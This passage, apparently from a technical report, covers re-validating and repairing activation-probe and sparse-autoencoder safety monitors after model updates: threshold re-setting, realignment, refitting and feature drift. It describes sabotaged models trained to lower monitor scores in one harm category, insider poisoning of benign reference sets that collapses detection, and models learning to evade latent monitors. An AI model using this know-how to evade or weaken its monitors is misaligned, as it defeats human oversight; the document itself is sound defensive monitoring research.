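A developer can learn much more from a small set by running the same prompts through both models. Suppose a monitor catches 75 of 100 harmful prompts on the old model and 65 of 100 on the new one. If each model had been given different prompts, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be 6.4 points, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

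Now suppose both tests used the same prompts, and the monitor missed 12 that it used to catch and caught 2 that it used to miss. The 86 prompts with unchanged results don't show whether the monitor got better or worse. If the update had no overall effect, each of the 14 that changed would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The standard error falls to 3.6 points.

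The advantage of reusing prompts depends on how many results change. If the monitor had missed 25 prompts it used to catch and caught 15 it used to miss, the standard error would be 6.2 points, only slightly smaller than with two separate sets. Reusing prompts also doesn't make the set more representative, so it can show that detection fell on these 100 prompts, but not that the monitor would catch 65% of real attacks.

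### Labels from the monitor's own deployment

McKenzie and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few labelled examples from the intended use can improve a monitor. They trained probes on synthetic data to detect high-stakes situations in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts and conversations in which a model uses tools. The average AUROC was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset to the training data raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

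In these experiments the inputs changed but the model didn't, so the figures may not apply to a model update. The figures also measure how well the probes rank cases, not how many they catch at a given false-positive rate. Before the extra labels, the probes had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

A set large enough to improve a probe can still be much too small to validate it. If 16 of 32 new examples are harmful and the monitor catches all 16, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%. The developer also can't use the same 32 examples for both training and validation, since a probe does better on prompts it was trained on.

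### Test prompts that leak into training

If a developer trains the new model on stored test prompts, the model may process them differently from similar prompts it has never seen, which could make the test a poor guide to real traffic. Stored prompts can get into the training data even when researchers try to filter them out. Before fine-tuning Mistral-7B, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from HH-harmless because their prompts matched stored ones exactly. But they checked only the first user message in each conversation, and some conversations have several. By the end of the longest run, 810 of the 6,400 training conversations contained a stored prompt in a later message. The leaked prompts made up about 8% of the benign prompts in that experiment and 6% of the harmful ones.

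Removing the leaked prompts did not overturn Shire and Kim's comparison of safety and general data, but it weakened the results for their estimated-rate check. In the safety fine-tunes, the check had cleared about 99% of undamaged cases with the leaked prompts included, but cleared only 78% without them. Shire and Kim tested one explanation for the drop, which failed, and they do not know the cause.

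A developer should therefore search every message of every training conversation for near-copies as well as exact matches. For some of their datasets, Shire and Kim grouped prompts that shared at least half of their three-word sequences and kept each group within a single split. This method would still miss a thorough paraphrase.

Data can also leak between the monitor's own training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues built 2,147 long attacks by inserting short harmful requests into code, then found that 1,711 of them used requests related to ones in the probe's training data. They tested generalisation on the remaining 436.

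A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't search the training data, so it has to assume that the data may include public sets such as XSTest. This is another reason to keep some private prompts.

### Wrong entries in the benign set

A few harmful prompts mislabelled as benign can noticeably lower the detection rate, because the threshold depends on the highest scores in the reference set. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If 1% of the reference set consists of ordinary harmful prompts mislabelled as benign, the threshold that flags 1% of the set rises to about 2.67, and detection falls to 63%.

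Deliberate tampering is much worse. Shire and Kim simulated an insider or data supplier who could write to a reference set of 1,000 prompts. When the set contained ten hostile entries and the developer re-set the threshold, the monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Five hostile entries were enough to cut detection by 10 percentage points in four of the nine comparisons. They tested only sets of 1,000, but a larger set should need proportionally more hostile entries, because more prompts lie above the threshold.

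The false-alarm count would not reveal this, because a threshold set to flag 1% of the reference set will flag 1% of it whatever it contains. The canary set would reveal it, because detection would collapse in every category, so the people who can edit the benign prompts should not also control the canaries. It also makes sense to read the highest-scoring benign prompts before using them to set a threshold. At a 1% target, that means reading ten prompts in a set of 1,000 or fifty in a set of 5,000.

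### Versions, access and deletion

Each set needs a fixed version, or nobody can tell whether a changed result comes from the model or from the data. Shire and Kim write each dataset file once and record its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file does. They treat a run as invalid if they can't identify the hashes of its inputs. The precaution was worthwhile, because they found 15 bad copies among their cached activations: eight were empty, one was cut short and six contained another file's data. No reported result had used them.

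A company can also use hashes to show an outside auditor, without handing over the prompts, that it used the same canary set before and after an update. Shire and Kim published their dataset splits this way, as identifiers and hashes without the text.

The labels need version numbers too, because definitions of harm change. Shire and Kim excluded successive releases of Llama Guard from their main comparisons because the list of hazard categories had changed along with the model. If a company decides that a kind of request it used to allow is harmful, it should relabel the affected prompts and score both models against the new labels.

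Prompts from real users match real traffic best but are the hardest to keep. They can contain personal information, and a company's privacy promises, its contracts or the law may require it to delete them after a certain time. Kramár and colleagues removed personal information from the user traffic in their benign sets. This wouldn't work for a monitor that detects personal data, because it would remove what the monitor is supposed to find. Its data needs invented names and account numbers in place of the real ones.

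When prompts expire, the developer should choose replacements and run them through the old model before retiring it. Without those results for comparison, the first measurement on the new set can't show whether the alarm rate has changed.

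## Repairing or retraining a monitor

A monitor that fails its tests on an updated model often needs only a small repair. The simplest repair changes only the threshold, T. More elaborate repairs rescale the probe's inputs or convert the new model's activations into approximations of the old ones. If none of these works, the developer can retrain the probe on labelled data, which produces a new monitor.

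### Re-setting the threshold

To re-set T, a developer runs the benign reference set through the new model, scores the activations with the old probe and applies the original rule for choosing T. The probe's weights, layer and input scaling stay the same.

Shire and Kim tried this on their nine first-phase comparisons, using 1,000 stored benign prompts. The false-positive rate, which had reached about fifteen times its target in the worst case, returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. On fresh benign prompts, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the re-set brought the rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine comparisons.

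These figures average over many random splits of the prompts, and a single re-set is less exact. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of benign examples:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error the developer will accept in either direction, at roughly 95% confidence. If r is 0.25, a 1% target requires 6,400 prompts and a 0.1% target requires 64,000.

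A developer who must keep the rate below a limit can set T higher. Berlin cites Tong, Feng and Li (2018), whose *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms* shows how to pick a rank in the sorted scores so that the true rate has a small, chosen probability of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% limit and a 5% risk of exceeding it, T has to be the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. This flags about 0.5% of benign prompts on average. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, detection would fall from 75% to 66%.

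Re-setting T fixes the false-alarm rate but can't restore detection lost in the update. After Mistral-7B v0.1's update from base to instruct, the monitor with its new T caught 35% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 40% on the old model. On WildGuardMix, detection ended at 63%, down from 71% before the update. In the other seven comparisons, detection ended close to its old level or above it.

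When an update lowers the scores, a re-set lowers the threshold T and can recover detection. It would probably recover most of the detection lost between the two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, because the monitor still ranked prompts well. A re-set does little for the sabotaged models that Shire and Kim trained. At the stronger setting, nine of those models lost at least 10 percentage points of detection in the targeted category at the old threshold, and eight still did after a re-set. The attack lowered scores in one harm category and left benign scores mostly unchanged, so there was little basis for lowering T.

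The benign prompts used to reset a monitor's threshold must come from the same population as those used to set the original threshold, and from a source that no attacker can edit. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

### Using live traffic instead of stored prompts

A company that did not keep its benign prompts might try to re-set T on unlabelled live traffic. One way is to find the share of old traffic that reached the old threshold, then choose a new threshold that the same share of new traffic reaches. Shire and Kim call this quantile transfer. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, giving 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

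Quantile transfer fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 4 of them along with 10 benign ones. Quantile transfer then sets the new threshold, T, to flag 14 prompts in 1,000. If 50 of the new prompts are harmful, more prompts score high, so T has to rise to keep the total at 14, and the monitor misses a larger share of the harmful ones. In the tests on Aegis 2.0, detection fell to between 21% and 23% when harmful prompts went from 1% to 5% of traffic, and to 5% or less when they reached 25%.

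### Recalibrating the whole score scale

Some services use several thresholds on the same score. Berlin, who works at Cisco, gives the example of blocking at a 0.1% false-positive rate, raising an alert at 1% and escalating at 10%. Re-setting each threshold separately means changing every system that uses the score. Berlin's method instead converts raw scores to a scale on which each value always has the same false-positive rate:

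1. Score a large set of benign inputs with the new version and sort the scores.
2. Label each score with the share of future benign inputs likely to reach it. For the k-th highest of n scores this is about k/n, with a small correction because the same sample supplied the threshold.
3. Interpolate between the labelled scores to get a curve.
4. Convert the curve to the fixed scale, on which 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%.

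A system that blocks at 0.5 can keep that rule through every release, although the raw score behind it changes.

Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, calibrating it on 59,706 legitimate transactions and measuring false positives on another 139,315. For target false-positive rates from 10% down to 0.1%, the measured rate was within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At 0.01% it was within 7.2%, but that figure is based on 13 flagged transactions, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. The scale continues down to one in a million by extrapolation. Under Berlin's planning rule, measuring even a one-in-100,000 rate to within half its value requires about 1.6 million benign inputs.

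The fraud test calibrated one detector, so it doesn't show how well the scale would hold over a series of language-model updates. The method also controls only false alarms. Berlin points out that a detector which had stopped catching anything would still calibrate to the same scale, and recommends comparing detection rates separately before release.

### Restandardising the inputs

Restandardisation uses the new model's activations to recompute the means and standard deviations that scale the probe's inputs. It keeps the weights, offset and T. If the update has shifted or stretched individual coordinates, restandardisation undoes the change.

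Shire and Kim found that the result depends heavily on which prompts supply the new statistics. With the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate ended at 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. In all seven Aegis 2.0 comparisons, the remaining error was within the range that sampling noise had already produced on the old model. With a simulated sample of live traffic, 1% of it harmful, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis 2.0 and 22 and 24 times the target on WildGuardMix. This was worse than no repair in eight of the nine comparisons.

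The overshoot occurs even if the update changes nothing. In the earlier example, benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 3 and T is 2.326. The stored means come from a training set that is half harmful, so an activation equal to those means scores 1.5, halfway between the classes. If a developer recomputes the means on benign prompts alone, the average benign activation equals the new means and scores 1.5 instead of 0. Every other score also rises by 1.5, and the monitor flags 20% of benign prompts instead of 1%. If 1% of the prompts used to recompute the means are harmful, scores still rise by 1.47.

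Changes in the standard deviations can add to the error. A set in which half the prompts are harmful varies more than benign traffic in the coordinates that separate the classes. Recomputing on traffic therefore gives smaller standard deviations in those coordinates, and dividing by them spreads the scores out. A reference set with too many harmful prompts shifts the means in the opposite direction, so scores fall and the monitor misses more attacks.

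Most of the benefit of restandardisation seems to come from correcting the means, which alone achieved about 76% of the improvement across the seven Aegis 2.0 comparisons. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, which Shire and Kim summarise, applied the same correction to compressed models and recovered most of the lost detection. However, restandardisation needs the half-harmful training set, and a developer who has that set can also refit the probe.

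### Realigning new activations with old ones

Realignment tries to convert each new activation into the one the old model would have produced. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, which gives pairs of activations h(x) and h′(x), and fits a matrix A and an offset c so that

A h′(x) + c ≈ h(x)

The old probe then scores the converted activation. For a linear probe, the developer can multiply the conversion matrix A into the probe's weights once, so the repair adds no computation when the monitor runs. The repair requires either the old model or its stored activations for the same prompts.

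Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Of these, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the two monitors with the most repairs recovered well beyond it. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes returned to at least 0.954, slightly above their original 0.951.

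Duan also fitted maps to shuffled pairs, in which each new activation was matched with the wrong prompt, and tried random rotations. Both made the probes much worse, so the real maps had captured something about how the update moved the activations.

Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried ridge regression and orthogonal Procrustes. Ridge regression finds the matrix that minimizes the squared error in predicting the old activations plus a penalty on large entries. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Shire and Kim fitted both maps on stored benign prompts and kept the probe and T frozen.

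With the ridge map, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases (nine first-phase comparisons, nine second-phase comparisons and nine fine-tunes). With the Procrustes map, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. But with either map, no probe's AUROC fell far enough to meet Duan's criteria for damage.

### Why the realignment results differ

Duan judged repairs by ranking, and Shire and Kim by the alarm rate at a fixed threshold. A map can restore one without restoring the other. Suppose a realigned probe gives every prompt in the running example 0.8 times its original score. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983 and the repair would be perfect by Duan's criterion. But at the fixed threshold, the monitor flags only 0.18% of benign prompts instead of 1%, and 54% of harmful ones instead of 75%.

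The probes also started in different conditions. Many of Duan's probes had lost much of their ability to rank prompts, and realignment could recover that ability. Before the repair, Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so realignment had almost nothing to improve but could disturb their scores.

Duan reports that no monitor needed score calibration after realignment. A test based on AUROC can't show that need, because ordinary score calibration keeps prompts in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. The result therefore doesn't establish that the monitors' alarm rates were right.

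It is less clear why the ridge map does worse than Procrustes on alarm rates. One possible reason is that its penalty pulls predictions towards the average, so the converted activations vary less than the originals. Shire and Kim tested this explanation, with mixed results. Its prediction about the spread of the realigned scores failed. In an early run, Procrustes came closer than the ridge map to the target alarm rate in most updates, as the explanation implied. But in a later comparison, which covered all layers and used differently trained probes, it did so in only two of seven updates.

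A map that leaves the rate off target can still be better than no repair. When Shire and Kim fitted a ridge map on both harmful and benign prompts, it was not clearly worse than no repair in any of seven updates. They summarize less reassuring results from *Fighting the Drift*, whose alignment method closed much of the gap with freshly trained probes but sometimes fell short of them and sometimes did worse than the untouched probe.

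A developer who realigns a monitor should therefore also re-set T on the realigned scores, with benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. A typical activation has about 4,000 coordinates, so a map fitted on 1,000 prompts can reproduce those prompts' old activations more accurately than it converts new ones. The scores on those prompts would then be a poor guide to scores on future traffic.

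### Refitting on labelled data

Refitting repeats the original recipe on the new model, including the choice of layer and T. It takes little compute, since the recipe in Shire and Kim's study uses only 4,000 training prompts. If the monitor reads replies, most of the work is labeling, because the old labels no longer apply.

Refitting helps most when a monitor's ranking has deteriorated, as in Duan's fine-tuned models, where it recovered nearly all the loss. There is little loss to recover when only the threshold is wrong, as in Shire and Kim's main comparisons, where the frozen probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before.

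The refitted probe is a new monitor, even if its training data is the same. Two probes with the same AUROC can make different mistakes, because many sets of weights separate the same training prompts. A refit could, for example, make the probe flag most long benign prompts, as the Gemini probe did, and a test on short prompts would miss this. Earlier results on jailbreaks, long inputs and individual harm categories apply only to the old weights, so the developer has to repeat those tests on prompts not used in the refit.

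A realigned linear probe also has new weights once the map is multiplied in, although they derive from the approved ones. These new weights weaken the case for always trying realignment first. Duan recommends retraining only monitors that stay degraded after realignment, because realignment needs no labels. Shire and Kim report that Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning. For a monitor that reads prompts and has good stored labels, retraining takes little more work than realignment, and both require a new detection test. Realignment is more attractive when the labels are missing or the monitor reads replies.

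Neither repair is reliable against a model trained to evade monitoring. Shire and Kim cite *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which found that a model could still evade monitors refitted on its ordinary activations. A newly trained probe can score well on a standard test set without being hard to evade.

### Probes built on anchor examples

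The repairs described so far start from a probe tied to one model's coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) try to avoid that dependence from the outset. They describe each input by its distance from each of a few hundred chosen examples, called anchors.

For an input x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x). They do the same for each anchor a₁ to aₖ, then compute the angle between the two vectors:

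rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Measuring an activation's angles to k anchors gives k numbers, whatever the model's hidden size or layer count, and an ordinary linear probe can learn from them. To move the probe to another model, the developer runs the same anchors through that model once, without labels, and applies the probe's old weights to the new angles.

If an update rotates all the activations together, including those of the anchors, the angles between them don't change. But an update that adds the same vector to every activation does change the angles, so an anchored probe's scores can still shift, and the developer still has to check the threshold.

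They also need more computation than a plain probe. In a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, g(x) has 131,072 coordinates, so comparing it with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications. That is 300 times as many as a linear probe needs on the same vector, but far fewer than a separate classifier model would need.

### How well anchored probes transfer

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and tested them on others from the same pool. When several trained probes were available, they picked the one that transferred best to the other training models, so the choice used no labels from the target model. The last column gives the share of AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, that remained after transfer.

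| Task | AUROC, trained on the same model | AUROC, transferred | Share above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quiz answer the model will choose | 0.995–1.000 | 0.983–0.999 | 99.1% |
| Which quiz answer is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether a reply is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Ordinary probes don't transfer like this. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same hidden size and layer count, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without raising an error. On the unsafe-reply task, Bakker and Louizos found that the transferred probe's average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

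The averages hide several failures. On TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, every transferred probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. On GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI open-weight model outside the original pool, the transferred maths probe scored only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. AUROC for unsafe replies to BeaverTails, a public set of safety prompts, was 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 on three models from outside the pool. The BeaverTails figures are noisy because at most 4.8% of the replies were unsafe.

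Transferring a probe reduces detection at a limited false-positive rate more than AUROC suggests. At a 10% false-positive rate, the transferred maths probe identified 39% of correct solutions, compared with 49% for an anchored probe trained on the same model. Production monitors usually operate at much lower false-positive rates. An unlabelled pass over the anchors has also not been shown to reveal failed transfers, and Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work. Transferring a probe can save labels in training, but a developer still needs them for validation.

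Tests on updates to the same model are more relevant to re-validation. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, froze them, and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | AUROC lost by ordinary probes | AUROC lost by anchored probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 |

Some of the anchored probes' advantage may come from combining layers, because they read all six layers together, while each ordinary probe reads one layer and the results are averaged over the six. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.130 on the 7B model, more than the ordinary probes did, so anchors alone can't explain the improvement. A company designing a new monitor could reasonably try anchored probes that combine layers, but the evidence doesn't justify skipping any test after an update.

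### From test result to repair

The following sequence starts from the tests described earlier and tries the cheapest suitable repair first.

1. If the hidden size or layer count has changed, go straight to refitting.
2. If detection has fallen in only one harm category, find out what the update changed before repairing anything. A re-set is unlikely to help, and the cause could be sabotage.
3. Otherwise, re-set T. Count false alarms on benign prompts that did not set it, and measure detection on the canary set at the new T. If both meet the standard on which the monitor was approved, keep the old probe.
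4. If detection is still too low, refit the probe and compare it with the old one at the same false-positive rate. If the fresh probe is good enough, validate it fully as a new monitor.
5. If there are too few reliable labels to refit, try realignment, set T on separate benign prompts and repeat the canary test.
6. If the fresh probe also fails, try other layers or a probe that combines several. If those fail too, the activations may no longer carry a signal that a simple probe can use.

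At that point a text classifier is the obvious replacement, though it costs more to run. If it reads only prompts, its earlier test results still hold after the update. It can fill in while the developer validates a new probe, or replace the probe permanently if updates arrive faster than the developer can validate new probes.

The decision to delay a release depends on how the monitor fails. If it catches enough attacks but raises too many false alarms, the developer can sometimes release on schedule and hire more reviewers or accept more blocked requests for a while. If it misses attacks that nothing else would catch, extra reviewers won't help, because the monitor never sends them those conversations. The developer should then keep the old model and its approved monitor in service until a repaired probe, a new probe or a text classifier passes validation. A company that builds on someone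 else's model can do the same only while the supplier still offers the old version.

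## Monitors built on sparse autoencoder features

Some monitors read activations indirectly, through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. After an update, the developer has both the autoencoder and the monitor to check, because both were built for the old model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with two halves. The encoder turns the activation h at one token into a long list of feature values, z, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

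z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec by minimising the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and it needs no labels. Some designs add a penalty for using too many features. The list z usually has many times more entries than h, but the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. Two common choices of σ are TopK, which keeps only the k largest values, and JumpReLU, which keeps any value above a cut-off learned for that feature.

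Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature fires on a token when its value in z is above zero. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts where it fires most strongly, and a person or language model writes a short label, such as "percent signs after numbers".

The simplest monitor flags a prompt when one chosen feature, perhaps labelled "instructions for making weapons", reaches a threshold at any token. A developer can also train a classifier on all the feature values, using labelled examples. After a model update, the autoencoder's dictionary can describe the new activations poorly in both designs, and the threshold or classifier can fit the new feature values poorly. The single-feature monitor also depends on its feature's label, which can become wrong even if the software stays the same.

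Before σ, each feature's value is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus an offset, like a linear probe's score. But σ can set a feature to zero because other features changed, which can't happen to a probe's score. Suppose TopK keeps the 100 largest features, and the monitored one ranks 95th on a harmful prompt, with a value of 2.4. An update leaves that value unchanged but lifts ten lower-ranked features above it. The monitored feature now ranks 105th, so TopK sets it to zero and the monitor misses the prompt. A probe with the same weights would have given the same score as before.

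Re-setting T wouldn't help the monitor catch this prompt, because it now has the same score as every benign prompt on which the feature doesn't fire. The developer could use the value before σ is applied instead, but the monitor would then be an ordinary linear probe.

### An old dictionary on a new model

Early results on reusing dictionaries were encouraging. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) replaced a chat model's activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the prediction loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's dictionary, and to 1.78 with a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. By this measure the old dictionary was almost as good as the new one,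 although it explained only 61% of the variance in the activations, compared with 69% for the new one.

On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary failed the same test, raising the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models.

The figures for both models leave out activations with unusually large norms, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token or at line breaks. The old dictionaries reconstructed these very badly. They are harder to exclude from a monitor. If the monitor uses a feature's highest value at any token, one badly encoded token at the start of every prompt could set off an alarm each time.

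*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from three families. Moving base-model dictionaries to chat models and chat conversations made reconstruction 7% to 8% worse. The change of text accounted for about 5% and the change of model for only 2% to 3%, so the update itself caused less than half of the loss.

Different features could fire in the two models even when reconstruction was good. On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the models' activations differed most, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either, and got ratios of 0.1 to 0.5. Their dictionaries allowed 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100.

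They also studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on benign ones, and took the top 64 in the base model and in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists, though some of the difference may come from the input format, since only the chat model received a chat template. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features reduced the chat model's safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features reduced them only to about 70%.

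A feature's label can go out of date when the model is updated. If a feature starts to fire on harmful instructions only after chat training, a label based on the base model's examples may not mention harm. A feature labelled as harmful may also stop responding to harmful prompts, which is worse for a monitor.

Further fine-tuning of a chat model can also change its feature values. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed their activations through Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google published for the original model. After training on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 was 0.980 for activations and 0.707 for feature values. After 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the figures were 0.960 and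 0.557. Layer 7 changed much less, with feature similarities of at least 0.87 on every task.

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. A difference of that size can push many features above or below their cut-offs. However, Chopra's similarity score combines thousands of features, so it can't show whether a particular monitor would have missed anything.

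The change may be concentrated in relatively few features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. They could partly predict which features these would be by putting worked solutions from the training data into the original model's prompt and recording which features changed most. Of the 100 features they predicted, 57 were among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. A developer could use this method for early warning that a monitored feature may change, but it missed 43 of the 100 most-changed features, so a feature's absence from the prediction is only weak evidence that it will stay stable.

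### Features in quantised models

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests each feature separately. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantised models, encoded both sets of activations with the original dictionary and calculated the correlation between each feature's old and new values. Duan classed features with a correlation above 0.9 as surviving, those below 0.5 as damaged and those in between as degraded. The test included only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model.

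These are the results for Gemma-2-2B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

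At 7 bits, the model's perplexity improved, meaning it predicted text better, but nearly a fifth of its features fell below the 0.9 cut-off. Duan did not establish why perplexity improved. A company that checked only perplexity before approving this model would have had no reason to recheck its monitors.

The rows for 4 and 5 bits probably overstate the damage in practice. Duan simulated the simplest form of quantisation, which rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, but services often use methods that reduce the rounding error. Linear probes ranked prompts almost as well at 4 bits in the earlier tests, which used some of those methods. The survival figures also depend on the cut-off. On a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with the 0.9 cut-off, but 80% would have with 0.8.

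Like AUROC, correlation stays the same if all of a feature's values halve, so the developer still has to count flags at T.

Duan's results do help with choosing a feature to monitor. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features whose peak values on the original model were in the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of those in the bottom quarter, because rounding error easily obscures a weak feature.

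### Retraining the dictionary

Replacing an out-of-date dictionary with one trained on the new model may not preserve the feature the monitor used. The feature can be missing even when both dictionaries are trained on the same model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

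Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would fire. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A useful harm feature could likewise be missing from another dictionary.

The 30% figure depends heavily on how the developer trains the dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70M at each of three limits on the number of features allowed per token. With a limit of 64, 64% of features had a match in both of the other dictionaries. With a limit of 128, 56% did, and with 256 only 3% did, partly because most of the features in those dictionaries rarely or never fired.

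Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. Features that rarely reappeared were more likely to respond to surface details such as word fragments, while those that reappeared reliably were more likely to have labels about phrases or broader meanings. This is mildly encouraging for a monitor that looks for a harmful topic.

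Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features collectively covered much the same region of activation space in each dictionary. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane with two features, and another might describe it with two different ones. A classifier retrained on all the features could still use the information in that plane, but a monitor that depends on one of the original two features would lose its input.

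These experiments retrained dictionaries on an unchanged model, so the chance of finding the old feature again is probably lower after a real update. They also mostly used small models, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

Fine-tuning the old dictionary takes much less compute than training a new one from random weights, and it might preserve more of the old features. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral dictionary on 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training from scratch, and got reconstructions of similar quality. They did not check whether the features were still as easy to interpret. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they were. As models trained repeatedly on their own output, the original dictionaries became less and less accurate. Fine-tuning the dictionaries largely restored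 reconstruction, but on Pythia the information needed for a task was spread over more features than before. That would hurt a monitor that uses a single feature more than a classifier that uses all of them.

### Finding a replacement feature

After retraining the dictionary, the developer has to build a new monitor, just as refitting a probe produces a new one. Entry 4,217 in the new dictionary is unrelated to entry 4,217 in the old one, so a classifier over many features needs retraining on labelled data, and a single-feature monitor needs a new feature, label and threshold.

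The developer can find candidate features for a single-feature monitor by running stored text through both models, each with its own dictionary, and looking for the new feature whose values correlate best with those of the old one. When Lim and colleagues tried this on their matched features, the median correlation between partners was 0.90 at the two settings with many matches, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. If a counterpart exists, it should therefore be easy to recognise.

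If no single new feature matches the old one, a weighted sum of several may be a fair substitute. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how well one dictionary could reproduce a map of the influences between features in another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, replacing each feature with its single best match scored 0.22, and replacing it with a combination of up to 32 features scored 0.57, which is still far from equivalent.

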